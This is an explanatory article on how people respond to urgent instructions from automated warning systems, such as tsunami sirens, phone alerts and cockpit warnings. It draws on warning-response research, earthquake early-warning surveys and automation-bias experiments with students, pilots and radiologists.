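# Human compliance with urgent instructions issued by automated systems

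## What counts as an urgent instruction from an automated system

On the evening of 29 November 2026, tsunami sirens sounded along the coast of Washington State with an instruction to move to higher ground immediately. KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026) reported that traffic out of Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000 people, came to a standstill. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reported that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck off Alaska's Aleutian Islands, but no tsunami threatened Washington and the National Weather Service had not issued a warning for the state.

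An urgent instruction is a message that tells a person to take a specific action at once to avoid harm, such as to evacuate, take cover, climb, brake or go to hospital. Many such messages now come from automated systems or pass through them on the way to the public. Here, an automated system is any machine that detects a condition and produces or sends a message about it, from a smoke alarm to a language model (an AI system that generates text) that drafts an evacuation notice.

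### Directives, alarms, advisories and recommendations

An urgent directive names an action and calls for it immediately. An alarm signals only that something is wrong, as a car's oil-pressure light does. An advisory describes a risk but leaves the response open, as in "ice is likely on the bridges tonight". A recommendation names an action for the recipient to consider, as when a navigation app suggests a route that saves four minutes. These messages differ in how much judgement they leave to the recipient. Someone who obeys "leave the building now by the north stairs" has accepted another party's view of the danger, how to respond and how much time there is to think.

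The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the message format behind US public alerts, makes much the same distinction through its codes. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the international standards body OASIS, requires a sender who describes an event to state its urgency. "Immediate" means that people should respond at once, "Expected" within the hour, and "Future" in the near future. A separate code gives the type of response. "Evacuate" and "Shelter" direct an action, "Monitor" means that people should follow sources of information, and "None" means that no action is recommended. A message coded "Immediate" and "Evacuate" is an urgent directive, while one coded "Immediate" and "None" is closer to an alarm. The response code and the written instruction are both optional, so a sender can issue a valid alert that announces extreme danger without saying what to do.

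Certainty is coded separately from urgency. "Likely" means a probability above roughly 50 per cent, and "Possible" covers threats at or below that level. These definitions allow a sender to pair "Immediate" with "Possible", so an urgent directive can be properly issued and still prove unnecessary more often than not.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sorts cockpit alerts by how fast the crew must react. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a "warning" is for conditions that need the crew's immediate awareness and response. A "caution" needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an "advisory" needs awareness and perhaps a later response. Alerts must also give pilots the information they need to work out the right action, if there is one. A cockpit warning may therefore be an alarm in the sense above, because it is extremely urgent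 but can leave the crew to choose what to do.

Labels are therefore a poor guide, and OASIS itself uses "warning", "alert" and "notification" interchangeably. Training can also turn a bare alarm into a directive. A siren's tone doesn't specify an action, but Matt Lessnau, a city council member in the coastal town of Ilwaco, said in a story carried by OPB that people raised on the coast learn that "that siren means go". So a signal counts as an urgent instruction when people have learned a single response to it.

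### From detection to withdrawal

Seven stages lie between a hazard and the end of the message about it.

| Stage | What happens | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor, a model or an observer picks up a condition | The detector misses a real threat or reports one that is absent |
| Decision to send | A person or a preset rule judges that the condition calls for a message | The rule or the person picks the wrong moment, area or action |
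| Approval | Someone with authority agrees to release the message | The approver lacks time or facts, agrees out of habit, or is out of reach |
| Proof of origin | The network or the recipient checks who sent the message | An impostor passes the check, or a genuine sender fails it |
| Delivery | Phones, sirens, broadcasters or displays carry the message | The message arrives late, in the wrong place or in a form nobody can understand |
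| Human response | People decide what to do, and try to do it | People ignore a right instruction, obey a wrong one, or cannot carry it out |
| Withdrawal | The sender cancels or corrects the message | The correction comes too late or misses people who received the original |

Some systems, such as household smoke alarms, detect, decide and deliver in one device. A smoke alarm has no approval stage, and it needs no proof of origin because the occupant can see it. In a public system, separate organisations are usually responsible for the stages, and an early error can pass every later check. Proof of origin, for example, shows who sent a message but not whether it is true. The state's own emergency agency decided to sound the Washington sirens, so even a perfect check of origin would have let the instruction through.

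Withdrawal is the stage that designers can most easily treat as an afterthought. It is fairly simple in a cockpit, because the FAA requires alerts to disappear once the condition that caused them has ended, and the pilot is sitting in front of the display. OASIS sketches a more elaborate procedure for public alerts. Officials notice the error on their own monitoring equipment and send a cancellation that refers to the mistaken alert. Telephone dialling systems stop partway through their lists, broadcasters carry the cancellation, and highway signs go back to normal. Even if every step works, a driver who has already left home with the radio off does not hear the cancellation. A message that withdraws an earlier alert is a retraction. The protocol has a separate code for an all-clear, which means that a threat no longer exists and is therefore misleading if there never was one.

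### The route of a US public alert

In the United States, public officials send emergency alerts to phones and broadcasters through a single federal gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes the process. A public body first applies to FEMA to become an alerting authority, a body permitted to send emergency alerts. In an emergency, its staff write the alert in FEMA-approved software and submit it to the gateway in the CAP format. The gateway authenticates the sender, checks the message's format, and passes it to the pathways the authority has chosen. The main ones are Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), which reach mobile phones in a chosen area, and the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which interrupts radio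 and television. Weather radio and internet feeds also carry alerts.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the last stage of delivery, which its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) describes. Mobile carriers generally use cell broadcast, a transmission from cell towers to all phones in range that doesn't require anyone to sign up. A message can contain up to 360 characters. Participating carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for old networks, old phones and phones with location services switched off. Broadcasters collect the CAP version of an alert from IPAWS over the internet and also monitor one another. One station transmits audio tones that encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time, and other stations pick up the tones and retransmit them in a "daisy chain". In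 June 2026 the FCC proposed that every alert be authenticated before transmission.

The gateway checks only the sender and the format of an alert, leaving the alerting authority to judge whether the threat is real. An official of the National Tsunami Warning Center told the Washington reporter that states and communities control their own siren policy, so outdoor sirens can bypass the federal route.

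The FCC proposed three goals for the national systems, one of which is to deliver instructions that help protect life and property. Commenters generally agreed with the goals. The US Geological Survey, which issues earthquake warnings, also supported them but objected that they cover what the systems can do and omit the safety outcomes the systems exist to achieve. The objection is fair, because a message can be delivered correctly and still fail to protect people who do not act on it.

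### Four degrees of human involvement

Systems that issue urgent directives differ in how much of the decision to send a person keeps. Four arrangements cover most of the range:

- A person writes and sends. A head teacher types an instruction to stay indoors and lock the doors, and sends it to every member of staff.
- A machine proposes and a person approves. The fire panel in a department store picks up smoke and alerts a guard, and the evacuation recording plays only if the guard presses a button.
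- A machine sends and a person can cancel. The panel picks up smoke and starts a countdown, and the recording plays at the end of it unless the guard stops it.
- A machine sends alone. A smoke alarm goes off in a bedroom at night.

The two department-store panels may use the same detector, guard and recording, but they differ in what happens when the guard does nothing, perhaps because he is at the other end of the building. The panel that needs his approval does not tell people to leave, while the panel he can only cancel tells them to leave when its countdown ends. Phrases such as "human oversight" cover both arrangements without distinguishing them. "Human sign-off" means a rule that a person must approve an instruction before it goes out, so it applies only to the first panel.

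OASIS designed its protocol for both warnings issued by people and warnings triggered automatically. In one of its scenarios, an incident commander at an industrial fire draws the danger zones on a portable computer, then orders evacuation within half a mile and shelter indoors for people downwind. In another, tsunami sirens stand on a beach in the Northwest, each with a sensor beside it. A siren sounds automatically when its sensor's readings, combined with those of the other devices, indicate an immediate threat. In Washington's actual network, however, trained staff at a warning centre open around the clock can trigger the sirens, according to the Washington Emergency Management Division.

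The four degrees simplify an older and finer scheme. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each of which can be automated to a different extent. Knowing that a person approved an instruction therefore doesn't tell us how much of the earlier work was automated. For example, a camera might spot a wildfire, software predict its path and a language model draft the evacuation order before a duty officer presses "send". The officer has approved the order, but machines supplied everything the officer knew about the fire. A machine that sends a warning without approval still depends on human decisions, such as the smoke level that engineers chose, years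 before the fire, to trigger a bedroom alarm.

### Obeying a wrong instruction and ignoring a right one

A detector gives a false alarm when it sends an alert without a threat or alerts people the threat does not concern. It misses when a real threat produces no alert. Compliance means following an alarm or instruction when it is given, which exposes people to false alarms. Reliance means taking no precautions while the system is silent. People who rely on the system assume it would have warned them of any threat, so they are exposed to misses.

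Once an instruction has arrived, the recipient can go wrong by obeying it when it is mistaken or by ignoring it when it is right. Expertise is no sure protection against the first error, because trained operators are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own checking. A little arithmetic shows why neither error can simply take priority. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, given that the alert has come. Over many alerts this is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. Let *C* be the cost of obeying a wrong instruction and *L* the loss from ignoring a right one. Obeying is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is to say when

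*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If staying put in a real tsunami is 99 times as bad as driving uphill needlessly, it makes sense to evacuate whenever the chance of a tsunami is above 1 per cent. An alert that is wrong 49 times out of 50 is therefore still worth obeying, because it is right 2 per cent of the time. This reasoning supports issuing directives about threats that are merely possible.

Unlike any single recipient, an alerting authority has reason to consider the combined effects of everyone obeying a wrong instruction. One household's needless drive does little harm, but a whole coast driving at once causes traffic jams and collisions. People who obey a wrong instruction may also ignore a correct one later. After the Washington sirens, Lessnau worried that residents would not trust the system when a real tsunami came.

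Many safeguards that reduce one failure increase the other. Drills and forceful wording make people move faster, whether or not the instruction is right. A higher detection threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Advice to confirm a message before acting on it protects people from hoaxes, but it lengthens milling, the time they spend checking a warning with others or with other sources before they act. An approval stage catches some errors but delays every correct message. How much the delay matters depends on the lead time, the interval between the warning and the harm. According to a recent state analysis cited in OPB's report, several towns on the Washington coast would have more than three hours before the first waves from a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska. Ten minutes of checking would matter little in that case, but after an earthquake just offshore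 it could take up much of the time available to escape.

The FAA's cockpit rule addresses both failures. Pilots must have a way to silence a faulty alert that interferes with flying the aircraft. But the control must not be so easy to reach that they use it by accident or reflex, and the display must show clearly that the alert is off. Mobile phones have a cruder version of this control. Their owners can opt out of every kind of wireless alert except the national one, and a person who does so after too many irrelevant messages will also miss the ones that matter.

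Better information is the main way to reduce both failures together. A siren that combines readings from several sensors can give fewer false alarms without reacting more slowly to a real wave. A second source also helps recipients, and OASIS expects people to be more likely to act when the same alert reaches them through several channels. But if a phone, a television and a highway sign all repeat one message from one gateway, their agreement shows that the alert is official but adds no evidence that the threat is real.

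## How people decide whether to act on a warning

People who receive a public warning seldom obey or dismiss it immediately. They first look out of the window, turn on the television or ring a relative. According to *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a research review by the US National Academies, people almost always delay before taking any protective action. Social scientists have studied public response to warnings since the 1950s, and two models describe most of what they think happens during that delay.

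### From hearing to acting

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), prepared for FEMA, reviews more than 200 studies and describes six stages in a person's response to a warning: hearing, understanding, believing, personalising, deciding and confirming.

An invented example shows how the stages fit together. At 4:05 on a weekday afternoon, phones near a creek display the message "Dam failure warning this area until 6:00 PM. Avoid flood areas. Check media." The message is 76 characters long, short enough for the 90-character version of an alert that US carriers must still send for older networks. One of the phones belongs to Ruth, who lives two streets from the water.

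Ruth first has to hear the alert. She may miss it because her phone is in another room. Mileti and Sorensen also count people as not hearing a warning if they have grown so used to its source that they no longer listen. She then interprets the message, perhaps not as the sender intended. One person may picture a flood as a high wall of water, and another as water up to the ankles. Ruth thinks of the puddles that fill Mill Street every spring.

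Next she considers whether the warning is real and accurate. Earlier false alarms might make her doubt it, although Mileti and Sorensen found no proof of such an effect for warnings in general. Even if Ruth believes that a dam is failing, she may not think that "this area" includes her house, and people who do not see themselves as the targets of a warning may well ignore it. She decides what to do only after considering these questions. If she decides to leave, events can still prevent her from going. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of a family that means to evacuate but can't find a pet. Ruth's obstacle is that her son is at a friend's house.

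Confirming comes last in the list but happens throughout. Ruth rings a neighbour, who tells her that the creek is already over the footbridge, and she no longer expects just puddles. People typically go through the stages again each time they receive new information, so their eventual response comes from a series of decisions. Mileti and Sorensen also allow for people who skip stages or take them in a different order, which makes the model hard to refute. It is more useful as a list of points where a warning can fail than as a prediction of what any one person will do.

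### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the same process in more detail. It can begin with a warning, with a sign of the hazard, such as the roar of water, or with the behaviour of other people, such as neighbours loading their cars. The person has to receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it, and these steps are largely automatic. A warning can fail at this stage because of its language alone. Before a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations.

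Ruth then forms an impression of the threat, of what she could do about it, and of the people and organisations involved, which Lindell and Perry call stakeholders. The public may see stakeholders as more or less expert, trustworthy and responsible for its protection. The short alert names no sender, so Ruth has nobody to judge. She now has to answer five questions.

| Question in the model | What the short alert leaves Ruth to work out |
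|---|---|
| "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" | Who sent the message, and whether the dam has failed or only might |
| "Do I need to take protective action?" | Whether the water would reach her street |
| "What can be done to achieve protection?" | Whether people in her position should drive away, walk uphill or go upstairs |
| "What is the best method of protection?" | Where to go, and which roads will stay dry |
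| "Does protective action need to be taken now?" | When the water will arrive, since 6:00 PM is only the time at which the alert expires |

If Ruth cannot answer a question, she works out what information she is missing, where she could get it and whether she needs it now. Once she has it, she returns to the question. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people repeating this search until it is too late to protect themselves.

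Mileti and Sorensen's stages of believing and personalising correspond roughly to the first two questions in the table. The newer model adds most to the stage of deciding, which it divides into finding possible actions, choosing among them and judging when to start. Someone who is fully convinced that a flood is coming can still get stuck at any of these steps. Lindell and Perry also describe a shortcut, in which an extremely credible or powerful source might obtain immediate and unquestioning compliance with an evacuation order, even without giving a reason.

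The evidence for the model is mixed. Across floods, eruptions, hurricanes and nuclear emergencies, people who believed more strongly in the threat were more likely to respond. But some studies of long-term precautions found no link with perceived risk, and Lindell and Perry concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. People also do not always do what they intend, which Lindell and Perry attribute mostly to practical obstacles, such as having no car, no safe route or family members in different parts of town.

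### Why people check first

The National Academies report that this checking, or milling, occurs regardless of the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it, so a faster alerting system does not remove it.

Milling can look like dithering, but it is often the sensible choice. The earlier symbols help to show why: *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *C* the cost of obeying wrongly and *L* the loss from ignoring wrongly. Suppose that a check would settle the matter, and let *q* be the probability that, in a real emergency, the time spent on it makes the escape fail. A person who acts at once expects to lose (1 − *p*)*C*. A person who checks first expects to lose *pqL*. Checking is the better choice when

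*q* < (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pL*).

In the earlier tsunami example, *L* is 99 times *C*. If an alert has a 2 per cent chance of being right, checking first is worthwhile as long as *q*, the chance that checking ruins the escape, is below about 50 per cent. That limit falls to about 1 per cent if the alert has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and to about a tenth of 1 per cent if it has a 90 per cent chance. Checking a trustworthy alert therefore makes sense only when there is plenty of time. With a day's notice of a hurricane, a phone call has almost no effect on the chance of escape. When the harm is seconds away, *q* is close to 1 and checking is effectively the same as ignoring the alert.

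Real checks are less reliable than this. A neighbour who has read the same alert may have nothing to add, although seeing that neighbour drive away is persuasive. People also misjudge *q*. Lindell and Perry found that people look for information when they believe they have more time than they need to reach safety. Many hurricane evacuees then leave at the last minute because they did not allow for bad weather and heavy traffic. They underestimate how long the escape will take, so a realistic departure time would help them more than a general appeal to hurry.

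According to Lindell and Perry, people spend anywhere from minutes to hours seeking confirmation of a warning. A single average would be of little use to a planner, because the delay depends so much on the time available. The National Academies report that the delay gets shorter as the harm comes closer, and that people respond faster to hazards they dread, such as chemical and nuclear accidents. In tornado research, the best lead time was between 15 minutes and just over 30, and people with much more notice were less likely to follow the guidance promptly.

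Besides milling, the time between an alert and a departure includes reuniting with family and preparing to leave, which the National Academies treat separately. Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes on the phone checking the alert, fifteen fetching her son and five packing. She leaves at 4:35, half an hour after the alert. A clearer message could save most of the ten minutes but would do little about the other twenty, which depend on where her son is and whether she has a bag ready. When the National Academies wrote, no study of a community-wide warning had tested whether people take longer to leave at night.

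Even people who have felt the danger themselves have a strong urge to contact others. *Behavioral Response in the Immediate Aftermath of Shaking* covers the first 30 minutes after earthquakes in Christchurch and Wellington, New Zealand, and Hitachi, Japan. The 793 respondents were most likely to contact family members and look for more information.

Milling creates problems when thousands of people do it at once. Lindell and Perry note that telephone circuits can be so overloaded that callers get no dial tone for hours or even days, and that emergency agencies are often too busy to answer. According to the National Academies, recipients also forward precisely targeted alerts to people outside the target zone. Forwarding can speed up a useful response, but someone who should shelter indoors may receive an evacuation instruction meant for a friend.

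### What a message should contain

A sender can shorten the search for information by answering likely questions in the warning itself. Ruth's alert might have been "Marlow County Sheriff: The Pine Creek dam is failing. Water will reach homes below Mill Street by 4:40 PM. Leave now. Go uphill to the high school on Oak Road." That is about 160 characters, less than half of the 360 that newer phones can show. It contains the five elements that Mileti and Sorensen recommended: the source, the hazard, the place, the time and guidance on what to do. The National Academies found repeated evidence that people are more likely to act promptly and appropriately when messages contain these elements.

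Some elements of a warning seem to matter more than others. In 2015, Wood, Bean, Liu and Boyd, working at a US research consortium on terrorism, tested phone messages about imminent threats. According to the National Academies, guidance and the time until impact played major roles, compared with the other elements, in whether people understood and believed the recommendation and could decide how to respond. The team concluded that alerts should state how long people have before the harm arrives. Alerts at the time instead gave the hour at which the message expired, as Ruth's first alert does. She could easily think "until 6:00 PM" gives her nearly two hours to get ready, when she has 35 minutes.

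Longer warnings do better in experiments. Researchers varied the length and content of tsunami warnings and measured whether people understood the message, believed it, thought it applied to them, could decide what to do, looked for more information before acting, and felt afraid. Compared with a short message, the revised versions improved understanding and made it easier to decide. Both differences were statistically significant, which means they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be small. Mileti and Sorensen had already called "keep it simple" a myth about public warnings, because people who have just been warned want more information than they usually get.

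However, Glik, of the University of California, Los Angeles, told the academies' committee that people under stress read only a few words of a phone alert and are unlikely to open a link in it. Both findings can be right, because volunteers in an experiment have nothing else to do and can read the whole message. If Glik is right about real emergencies, the order of the words matters as well as their number. In the sheriff's message, "Leave now" comes after more than 100 characters. Moving it to the front would put it where frightened readers would see it, but would also push back the sender's name, which helps people believe the message.

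The National Academies reported in 2018 that no research on US phone alerts had tested 360-character messages, because the studies predated the longer format. In June 2026, the FCC proposed retiring the 90-character version. It also asked whether alerts should display a symbol for the type of emergency, which might help people who take in only a few words.

Research from the 1990s favours warnings that are clear, specific, accurate, consistent and certain. The National Academies cite advice that officials should sound confident even when they are unsure of the facts, especially about what the public should do. But they also report that people may disregard a source they suspect of withholding part of the truth. A sender can address both concerns by being firm about the action and candid about the threat, as in "Leave now. The dam may fail." Presenting a possible failure as certain gains some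 compliance now but risks the sender's credibility if the dam holds.

All these experiments are limited because participants know that no dam is failing and do not have to collect a child before leaving. They can rate how well they understand a warning and how easily they could decide what to do. Those ratings are good evidence that the warning is clear, but they do not show how much sooner people would leave home in a real emergency.

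### Do warnings cause panic?

Disaster research gives little support to the fear that warnings cause panic, if panic means frightened flight that puts people in more danger. That fear gives officials a reason to soften or delay warnings. Mileti and Sorensen list public panic and hysteria among the myths that field investigations contradict. Lindell and Perry write that "panic rarely occurs", and that people who respond badly to a disaster more often lack information than the ability to think clearly. Milling is also evidence against panic, because people who call their relatives to compare information are still thinking clearly.

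News reports often use the word "panic" for other behavior. KIRO 7 said in a headline that the false alarm from the Washington tsunami sirens had caused "panic", but the drivers stuck on the road out of Ocean Shores were evacuating as the siren had instructed. Calmer drivers would have been stuck in the same traffic, and the remedy is to plan routes and stagger departures.

The magnitude 6.2 earthquake that struck beneath the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025 is a more serious counter-example. Many people in the region received an alert on their phones. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, cite news reports that at least 359 people in Istanbul were injured, mainly because of panic rather than building damage. But the figure does not separate people who had received an alert from people who had only felt their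 building shake, which is frightening by itself. A few hundred injuries in a city of about 15 million are also compatible with panic being rare.

Disaster researchers have recorded people doing too little much more often than panicking. Lindell and Perry describe a routine tendency to keep treating a situation as normal despite evidence that it is not. They also found that people delay protective action even when danger is imminent, because it takes time and money they would rather spend on something else. An official who weakens a message to prevent panic therefore makes it more likely that people will do too little, which is the more common problem.

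### The seconds after an earthquake alert

Earthquake alerts leave no time to phone anyone before acting. Google's Android system detects the first waves through the motion sensors in people's phones and sends a warning ahead of the stronger shaking. The warning may give people only a few seconds, according to Harvard's earth sciences department (Harvard EPS, 2026). On 24 June 2026 the system sent 1.4 million alerts of its most urgent kind to phones in Venezuela, according to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty (Harvard FAS). Such alerts ask people to protect themselves, for example to "drop, cover, and hold on", which means getting down on the floor, sheltering under something sturdy and gripping it until the shaking stops.

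In Japan, most people who receive an earthquake warning do not act to protect themselves. Nakayachi, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan*, surveyed 299 people about a warning for Gunma and neighbouring regions in June 2018. Most had stayed still because they were concentrating on bracing themselves mentally, not for safety. A second survey, of 450 people after an earthquake off Chiba the following month, gave similar results.

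*Effects of Disaster Literacy Factors on People's Reaction* (Ohtomo, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to a national survey from August 2022. It uses the 491 respondents who had received a warning of a past earthquake and remembered what they were doing at the time.

- 35 per cent reported a physical response, such as getting under a table, protecting their head or holding on to something.
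- 52 per cent reported only motionless responses, such as waiting for the shaking or looking for information about the warning.
- 13 per cent reported doing nothing.

Even the 35 per cent may be too high. The question covered both what people did and what they were "about to do", so some of those who reported a physical response may never have moved. They were also recalling a past event, and people tend to remember such events as more orderly than they were.

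People were more likely to respond actively if they or a relative had been through a disaster, if they expected a major earthquake nearby, or if they had made more preparations at home. Disaster experience multiplied the odds of a more active response by about 1.8 (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). Having seen a local hazard map made no detectable difference. Ohtomo and colleagues infer that when people have only a few seconds, they act on vivid images of disaster rather than reasoning. Another possible explanation is that cautious people both prepare for earthquakes and take cover during them. If so, handing out emergency kits would change little.

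Phones may be part of the reason people don't act on warnings, because reading an instruction takes up some of the seconds in which they could be moving. According to Doshisha University, a 2024 paper by Nakayachi, Yokoi and Goltz found that most people alerted by phone took no protective action, and suggested that these people lacked the training to respond. Ohtomo and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that recipients tend to look at their screens.

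Users of Android alerts appear to do better. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports on a survey attached to Google's alerts, which more than 1.5 million people answered. The most common response to the stronger "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and plays a loud sound, was to drop, cover and hold on. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that people who received alerts for the Marmara earthquake were "highly likely" to protect themselves or warn others.

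The Android results conflict with the Japanese ones less than they seem to. The most common response can still be that of a minority, and warning someone else is useful but is not taking cover. Many people also answered about alerts that had come too late to prompt any action. In the Google survey, 36 per cent of respondents received the alert before they noticed any shaking, 28 per cent during it and 23 per cent afterwards, according to Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users*. People who took cover after the shaking began may have been responding to the shaking rather than the alert. The survey was also voluntary, so people who had done something worth reporting were probably more likely to answer.

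Instead of a questionnaire, Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini, a language model, to analyse 511 posts on X about the Marmara alerts. Only 78 posts made it clear when the alert had arrived, and 55 per cent of those put it before the shaking. When the researchers checked the results by hand, they found that Gemini had counted as "drop and cover" some posts that only included a screenshot of the alert, which contains that standard advice. People who post about an alert are also a self-selected group, and in Istanbul far more of them had received the milder "Be Aware" message than the one that calls for action.

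Comparing people who received an alert with people who did not is more informative, and Goltz (2024) did this after the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula. In his preliminary results, people who had received a warning were more likely than others to respond actively and to drop, cover and hold on. This is consistent with the Japanese surveys, because an alert can increase the share of people who take cover even if most still do not. But the two groups may have been in different places when the shaking began, because warnings often arrive too late for people closest to the epicentre, where the shaking is strongest. In the United States, preliminary results from the largest earthquake for which researchers have such data suggest that people responded much as they had in earlier surveys.

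All of these surveys also leave out people who died or were too badly hurt to fill in a form. This omission matters little after moderate shaking, but it could matter a great deal after an earthquake that collapses buildings, when the benefit of taking cover would be easiest to see.

People's satisfaction with a warning does not show that it protected them. In the Google survey, 85 per cent of respondents called the alerts "very helpful", as did 79 per cent of those who had felt no earthquake. *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* found that residents also thought the warnings effective, because they had been able to prepare themselves mentally, and that they expected to do the same next time. Mental preparation may be enough for someone far from the epicentre, but it does not protect someone beneath a heavy bookcase.

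In June 2026 the FCC asked how to make US earthquake alerts better at getting people's attention. More noticeable alerts would help people who miss them or mistake them for ordinary notifications. But Ohtomo and colleagues analysed a survey of 491 people who had all received a warning, and about two-thirds reported no physical response to it. These people would have learned nothing new from a louder tone. Regular drills might help more, because someone who has practised getting under a table has less to work out when the phone sounds.

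## Why trained operators follow wrong automated advice

Pilots, doctors and other trained operators sometimes act on a wrong automated message when checking their own instruments would have revealed the error. Psychologists call this a commission error. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a falling oil-pressure gauge because no alert sounded. Automation bias produces both errors, since it leads operators to comply with wrong messages and to rely too much on the machine to alert them to problems.

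### The gauge experiment

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known demonstration, which tested students rather than pilots. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short simulated flights at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and named the button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

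Of the 100 events, the aid did not announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 per cent, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and all but one student followed at least one.

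Even so, the aid raised the average score from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. The aided group made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop improving the average score once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a cockpit one wrong engine shutdown can outweigh many prompt button presses.

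The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was really 94 per cent, yet they still obeyed most of its wrong directives. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, but commission errors were more closely linked to the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match).

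### Pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of highly automated airliners. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights, in which the alerting display showed a false engine fire warning. The pilots had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

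The pilots' action is easier to defend than their answers suggest. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, but a real fire could destroy it, so obeying even a doubtful fire message may be the safer choice. Still, checking the other indicators first would have taken little time, and the pilots considered it necessary.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An operator's sincere report of having checked is therefore weak evidence that they did. Operators who misremember in this way may also fail to learn from the mistake, because they believe they followed the procedure.

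### Where attention goes

An operator who obeys a wrong directive may have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or may never have looked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying a damaged aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student chose 18 times which source to follow, and was told the reliability of both each time. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01. Students generally chose the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

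The bias disappeared when both sources were equally visible, and Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check automated advice, not because they give it extra weight. This explanation is persuasive for the gauge experiment, but students reading a scenario are not also flying an aircraft, and real operators rarely know exactly how reliable each source is.

Parasuraman and Manzey developed a fuller account in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. An operator with several tasks has limited attention, so when a machine monitors one of them, the operator focuses more on the others and checks the raw data, such as gauge readings, less often. Because the machine is usually right, these missed checks usually do no harm, and the operator checks even less. Noticing a failure can bring the operator's attention back to the data. Inattention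 can also make an operator look at a gauge without taking in the reading. An operator who doesn't check the data, or doesn't take it in, may miss a problem that the machine fails to report (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error).

The account fits the gauge experiment well, because the joystick competed for the students' attention. It is less convincing for someone with a single task, such as a radiologist reading an X-ray. For the radiologist, the difficulty of checking may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. The students could see at a glance whether a gauge was in the red, but a radiologist can check a suggested diagnosis only by making the diagnosis again. An official approving a machine-written evacuation notice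 is closer to the radiologist's position.

### Why experience and training help only partly

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists of varying experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

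| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases. Each group was less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Part of that drop reflects the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice.

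Experienced people also tend to benefit less from an aid. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists in blood diseases. Biased output sharply reduced the gains. The people who benefit most from an aid are therefore likely to be the least able to recognise its mistakes.

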